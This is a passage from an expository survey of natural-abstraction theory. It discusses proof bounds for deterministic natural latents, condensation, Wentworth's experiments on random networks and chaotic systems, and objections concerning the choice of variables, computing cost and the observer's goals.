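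In August 2026 Lorell announced a proof that he had produced with the help of large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any X₁ and X₂ with finitely many values and any latent Λ, some deterministic latent satisfies

total deterministic error ≤ C × total stochastic error.

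Each total is the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors. The proof gave C = 1,771. Before Lorell's announcement, a second researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean without using AI. The proof also works for that version, which makes it less likely that the computer checked a different statement from the intended one.

Contributors to the same project later reported lowering C to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor reported a proof that C must be at least 1.948, a little above the 1.82 from the earlier searches. A reported extension covers more than two parts, with a constant that depends on the number of parts.

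The proof settles the conjecture in principle, but the known constants are too large for most uses. With C = 96, guaranteeing a deterministic latent with total error below 1 bit requires a stochastic latent with total error below about 0.01 bits. For the third batch of coin flips, the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.62 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 60 bits. A latent that is constant has a total error of only 3.9 bits, and the ten ranges in the coin table give about 1.4 bits. Lorell hopes for a value of C between 2 and 5 and for a proof that people can follow, since he considered the existing one unfit to write out in prose.

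The theorem bounds the sum of the errors because sometimes every deterministic latent with no more mediation error than the stochastic one has a much larger redundancy error. In the example of the coin and its noisy record, let Λ show the coin's result 1 per cent of the time and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits and its total redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A constant has a slightly larger mediation error, 0.5 bits, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, 100 times that of Λ. Showing the result less often makes this ratio arbitrarily large.

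### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, another recent approach to concepts, starts from compression. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains the connection through entropy, which is approximately the shortest average length of a code for a variable. Compressing a collection of variables into one file makes the file short, but answering a question about a single variable may then require unpacking all of it. The aim of condensation is to organise the information so that answering each question requires reading as little as possible.

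We can picture the latent variables as notebooks, each labelled with the observables it helps to reconstruct. To recover a group of observables, we read every notebook whose label lists at least one of them. A notebook needn't repeat anything from those with wider labels. The total length of the notebooks we read is always at least the joint entropy of the group. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every group at once.

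With two observables, a perfect condensation has one shared notebook and a private notebook for each observable, and the shared notebook is an exact natural latent. Reading the shared notebook and X₁'s private one takes only H(X₁) bits, so X₁ determines both. By the same reasoning, X₂ also determines the shared notebook. Reading all three takes only H(X₁,X₂) bits, so the private notebooks are independent given the shared one, and therefore so are X₁ and X₂.

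Condensation is more flexible with three or more observables, because it allows information that only some of them share. Suppose three letters all mention the same date, and the first two mention the same storm. No variable can be recovered from each letter alone and also make all three independent, because the date leaves the first two connected through the storm, and the storm can't be recovered from the third. A condensation can put the date in a notebook for all three letters and the storm in another for the first two.

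## Experiments, the choice of variables and the role of the observer

The theorems about natural latents give conditions under which two observers' concepts must match. They don't show that the information that survives at a distance corresponds to concepts people have, such as "tree" or "gear". To find out, Wentworth planned in 2021 to write a program that takes a simulation of a system and returns its natural abstractions, so people could compare them with their own concepts. His first published test was his most detailed.

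### A random network of 50,000 variables

*Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021) describes the test. Wentworth scattered 50,000 points on a plane and joined neighbouring points into triangles, so most pairs of points were many links apart, as in physical space. Each point was a variable equal to a weighted sum of its parents plus independent normal noise. He drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. A solid object whose small parts push on one another while heat jostles them should behave roughly this way.

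He then picked two distant neighbourhoods, X with 109 variables and Y with 129, and worked out how many numbers it takes to summarise everything in X that is relevant to Y. For normal variables with mean zero, the best forecast of Y is

E[Y | X] = C_YX C_XX⁻¹ X,

where C_YX is the table of covariances between the variables in Y and those in X, and C_XX is the same table for X with itself. If C_YX has rank r, meaning that all its rows are combinations of only r rows, the forecast depends on just r weighted sums of the variables in X. The rank equals the number of singular values that are not zero. These values measure how strongly X and Y vary together along a series of perpendicular directions. The table gives the six largest for X with Y, and for X with a third neighbourhood.

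| Direction | X with Y | X with a third neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 × 10^5 | 7.5 × 10^11 |
| 2 | 122 | 5.9 × 10^10 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 2.5 × 10^8 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 2,240 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 14.6 |
| 6 | 0.00001 | 2.5 |

A slide in a talk by Wentworth also shows the first five values for X with Y, without a description of the network. He counted at most seven nonzero values for the first pair and at most eight for the second, but thought the true number was about three for each. He attributed the rest to rounding error, since he trusted the calculation only to about one part in 10^8 of the largest value. The first two directions in X were nearly the same for both pairs, with correlations of about 0.996, so two of the few numbers needed for each pair were useful for both.

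Part of this could have been trivial, because the variables on the edge of X form a Markov blanket and are therefore a valid summary whichever distant neighbourhood one picks. When Wentworth enlarged X to check, the number of edge variables grew but the size of the summary stayed constant.

Wentworth also tried a network with links between random pairs of points, where every variable is only a few steps from every other. The summaries grew to about 10 or 12 numbers, and those for different neighbourhoods only sometimes matched. With small weights, noise wipes out all the information over a distance, and with large ones a single pattern dominates the network. He chose weights on the boundary between these cases, reasoning that a system with compact summaries there should have them at any weight size.

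The estimate of three is less secure than the upper limits. Comparing each singular value with the largest is a sensible test for rounding error, but it doesn't measure how much information the variables share. Suppose two pairs of variables each have a correlation of 0.99, so each pair shares 2.8 bits. If the variables in one pair have standard deviations of 1,000 and those in the other 0.001, their covariances are 990,000 and 0.00000099, and the test would discard the second pair. In the right-hand column of the table, the cutoff for rounding error is about 7,500. The fourth value, 2,240, is below the cutoff and might be rounding error, but it might also represent several bits.

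A long series of linear steps should also produce a steep fall. If one combination of variables grows by 10 per cent at each layer and another shrinks by 10 per cent, they differ by a factor of about 23,000 after 50 layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that smooth systems without chaos have compact summaries, but it provides no evidence about human concepts, because nobody has words for the parts of a random network.

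### Chaos, the Game of Life and image networks

Wentworth suggested a version with recognisable objects: simulate some solid bodies, calculate how each final position and velocity responds to small changes in the initial ones, and find the singular vectors of the resulting matrix. He predicted that each vector would pick out the particles of one object. A reader built such a simulation with hundreds of particles and ran it for more than 1,000 steps. The singular values grew extremely large, even in an arrangement that looked stable. Wentworth suspected that this was because the individual particles moved chaotically.

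Chaos was also why he abandoned linear approximations later that year. For example, suppose a number starts between 0 and 1, doubles at each step and picks up noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 each time. If it can grow without limit, the starting value's contribution soon dwarfs the noise added at each step, and an observer can recover the starting value to within about 0.006 after any number of steps. Now suppose the number is a position on a circle of length 1, so that 1.3 is the same place as 0.3. After ten steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about six times the length of the circle, and an observer can learn practically nothing about the starting value from the position. Both systems have a slope of 2 at every point, so a linear approximation near any one point is the same for both, even though only the first preserves information about the starting value.

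*The Plan − 2022 Update* reports that Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade each later tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, and that this "basically did not work". The game looks like a hard case for the theory. Its best-known moving patterns, gliders, cross empty space unchanged but usually break up when they hit something, so they carry information only a short way on a crowded grid.

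The other attempt was a search for "local" natural abstractions inside a network that generates images. Wentworth said it worked "quite well", though he had not written it up. He later explained that the network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to turn natural latents into an image editor. The idea was that a user could, for example, move one person's head by changing the right variables inside a standard image generator. The editor did not work very well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake because they had learned so little from it. Wentworth thought the results were about as good as those on the handwritten digits. But he had been satisfied in that earlier trial if anything in the image moved in a natural way, so the claim that it worked "quite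 well" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluids. They eventually aimed to build a simulator that would find its own summary variables at each scale, so engineers would not have to choose them by hand. By the end of 2024, the work had produced nothing notable.

*Natural Abstractions* pointed out in March 2023 that no major empirical test had appeared almost two years after the project began, although in April, September and December 2021 Wentworth had been optimistic about running experiments soon. Published tests of natural latents are still scarce, and a survey of the field, also titled *Natural Abstractions*, lists mostly theoretical work. According to the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, work on natural latents continued that year but was no longer the main focus. The intention is still to check the mathematics against many ordinary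 physical systems.

### What similar networks can show

Researchers have collected much more evidence on whether different neural networks learn similar features, which Lang, Chan and Jenner describe as mixed. Different image networks often have similar circuits and highly correlated neurons, and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But Li and colleagues found in 2014 that some features appear in one network and not in another. In 2019, McCoy, Min and Linzen showed that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalise differently on later tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on small algebra problems and found that the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order.

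Animal brains also share some features and differ in others. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. These neurons form a pinwheel pattern across the visual cortex in some mammals but not others.

This evidence bears on the convergence claim, but it doesn't test whether the shared features are information that survives at a distance. Many image networks learn to detect edges, for instance, because edges efficiently encode a small patch of an image, but the exact position of an edge may reveal almost nothing about the other side of the picture. Networks can also learn the same features because their training data are similar. Most image networks were trained on photographs that people took, at human scale, of things people found interesting.

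To test the whole hypothesis, researchers would first calculate which information survives in some environment, without looking at any network. They would then train several networks in that environment and check whether the networks represent that information and little else. Wentworth has not managed the initial calculation outside linear systems and small trials.

### Cutting the world into variables

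Even a perfect algorithm would need a list of variables to start from, and the answer can depend on the list. *Natural Abstractions* gives the example of two particles on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂, known to lie on the same side of zero. Either position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre, c = (x₁ + x₂)/2, and its separation, d = x₁ − x₂. The centre still reveals the side but the separation does not, so the side is no longer redundant.

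Suppose both particles are between 0 and 1 or both are between −1 and 0, with all such pairs of positions equally likely. Then x₁ and x₂ share exactly 1 bit of information, which is the side of 0 the particles are on. The centre and the separation share 0.44 bits, because a centre close to −1, 0 or 1 leaves room only for a small separation. None of this shared information is about the side, so if we resample the centre while holding the separation fixed, the pair switches sides half the time. The side is therefore a perfect natural latent when the variables are x₁ and x₂, but fails the redundancy condition completely when they are the centre and the separation.

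The problem is quite general, because almost any system of continuous variables can be rewritten as a list of independent numbers with no redundancy. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are estimates of a gear's rotation speed from two different patches, and we replace v₂ with w, its percentile among the values expected given v₁. We can recover v₂ from v₁ and w, so the new description loses no information. Yet w is independent of v₁, since it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 whatever v₁ is. With more variables, we can repeat this step for each one in turn, using its percentile given all the earlier variables.

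Wentworth's other writing suggests a reply. He prefers to describe the world as a network of local causes because the equations of physics are generally local in space and time. An instrument at the second patch can measure v₂, but measuring w also requires a reading from the first patch, which might be far away. Likewise, finding the separation of two particles requires examining both. Requiring each variable to describe what happens in one small region would therefore rule out the percentile trick.

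This reply seems right but leaves many choices open. Locality doesn't determine how large the regions should be, or whether a region should stay fixed or follow a moving object. For a pencil that rolls across a desk, fixed regions and moving ones give different variables. Some of the things people most want AI systems to understand, such as prices and promises, also have no obvious location.

### Encoding and computing cost

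Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard the information is to use. For example, as x runs from 1 to 22, the remainder when 5^x is divided by 23 takes each of those values once, in a scrambled order. If 23 is replaced by a well-chosen prime of several hundred digits, and 5 by a suitable base, a computer can still calculate the remainder quickly, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover x from it on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers call such a function a one-way permutation. The remainder determines x, so it contains all the information about x, but in practice it is useless for finding x.

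Lang, Chan and Jenner use this to criticise the claim that shared abstractions would make alignment easier, which assumes that people could translate an AI system's concepts into their own. The two-agent theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so it would still hold if Bob stored his latent in a scrambled form that Alice had no feasible way to read. They contrast Wentworth's version with that of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who expects different networks to share circuits, and therefore methods of computing as well as information.

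One answer is that a mind has no reason to scramble its own concepts, since it would have to unscramble them whenever it used them. In a related argument, Wentworth accepts that a mind could manage without natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but says it might need exponentially more computing power or data. Minds with limited resources should therefore end up with the less demanding summaries. This is a good reason to expect them to drop useless detail, but a weaker reason to expect two minds to store what they keep in forms that are easy to translate.

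Researchers have developed versions of information theory that account for computing limits, and Lang, Chan and Jenner think the existing results might mostly carry over. The Telephone Theorem would need changes, however. Suppose one player in the children's game of telephone whispers the message in cipher, and the next, who knows the key, whispers it in plain words. A listener without the key could understand only the second whisper. Usable information can therefore increase along a chain, but the theorem's proof relies on information never increasing.

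### The observer's goals and senses

A third objection is that surviving information matters only to observers who can detect it and have some use for it. Two robots might explore the same world, one with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera. The second may never form the concept "blue", however much colour information surrounds it. Goals also affect which concepts an observer needs. Two players might watch the same grid of pixels, one paid according to how many are lit in the top half and the other according to how many are lit in the middle. Each needs a concept that is useless to the other. If the pixels are independent of one another, no part of the grid contains information about any other part, so the theory supplies no natural abstraction and the players' concepts come entirely from their payoffs.

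If the players in the second example compete, each has to predict the other's moves, so both have reason to learn both concepts. Wentworth agrees that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. The length of the metre, for example, is a human convention, but there are now so many rulers that a visitor to Earth could recover it from almost any of them.

His general answer is that information at a distance is a property of the universe, as energy conservation is. Aliens might do physics in a form we would not recognise, but their predictions would be wrong if they violated energy conservation. Similarly, after a short time only a few numbers help any observer predict a gas's behaviour. Goals and senses affect which natural abstractions an observer picks up, but not which ones exist. An alien who had never seen Earth, or had no interest in its surface, would lack the concept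 of a tree.

Once someone has fixed the variables, the noise and the distance, the number of surviving bits is a fact about the system. But the gas is an unusually favourable case, because almost everything else fades quickly and any observer can easily store the few numbers left. Suppose instead that ten equally informative features survive and each observer can store only three. Two observers who choose at random will have, on average, fewer than one feature in common. Their choices will depend on what they want, so the environment alone cannot guarantee shared concepts when the full summary is too large to store.

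The theorems also don't show that the available concepts are roughly discrete, which the hypothesis requires. As *Natural Abstractions* notes, the theorems define all the surviving information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts.

Navigation shows how different two descriptions of the same facts can be. Some traditional navigators in the Pacific track a voyage between two islands by imagining a third and following its bearing against the stars. Western anthropologists, used to maps seen from above, struggled to understand this. Some took the third island for an emergency refuge, although it may not exist. The navigators found the maps just as hard to follow. Both methods track the boat's position, so they preserve the same information and differ only in how they encode it, but people with the same kind of brain had great difficulty translating between them.

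The case for shared concepts is weakest where a concept refers to the mind that uses it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an advanced AI system. He expects the system's concepts to differ much more from human ones when they involve its own workings. For example, it might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not a property of the environment and the system may have nothing like human effort.
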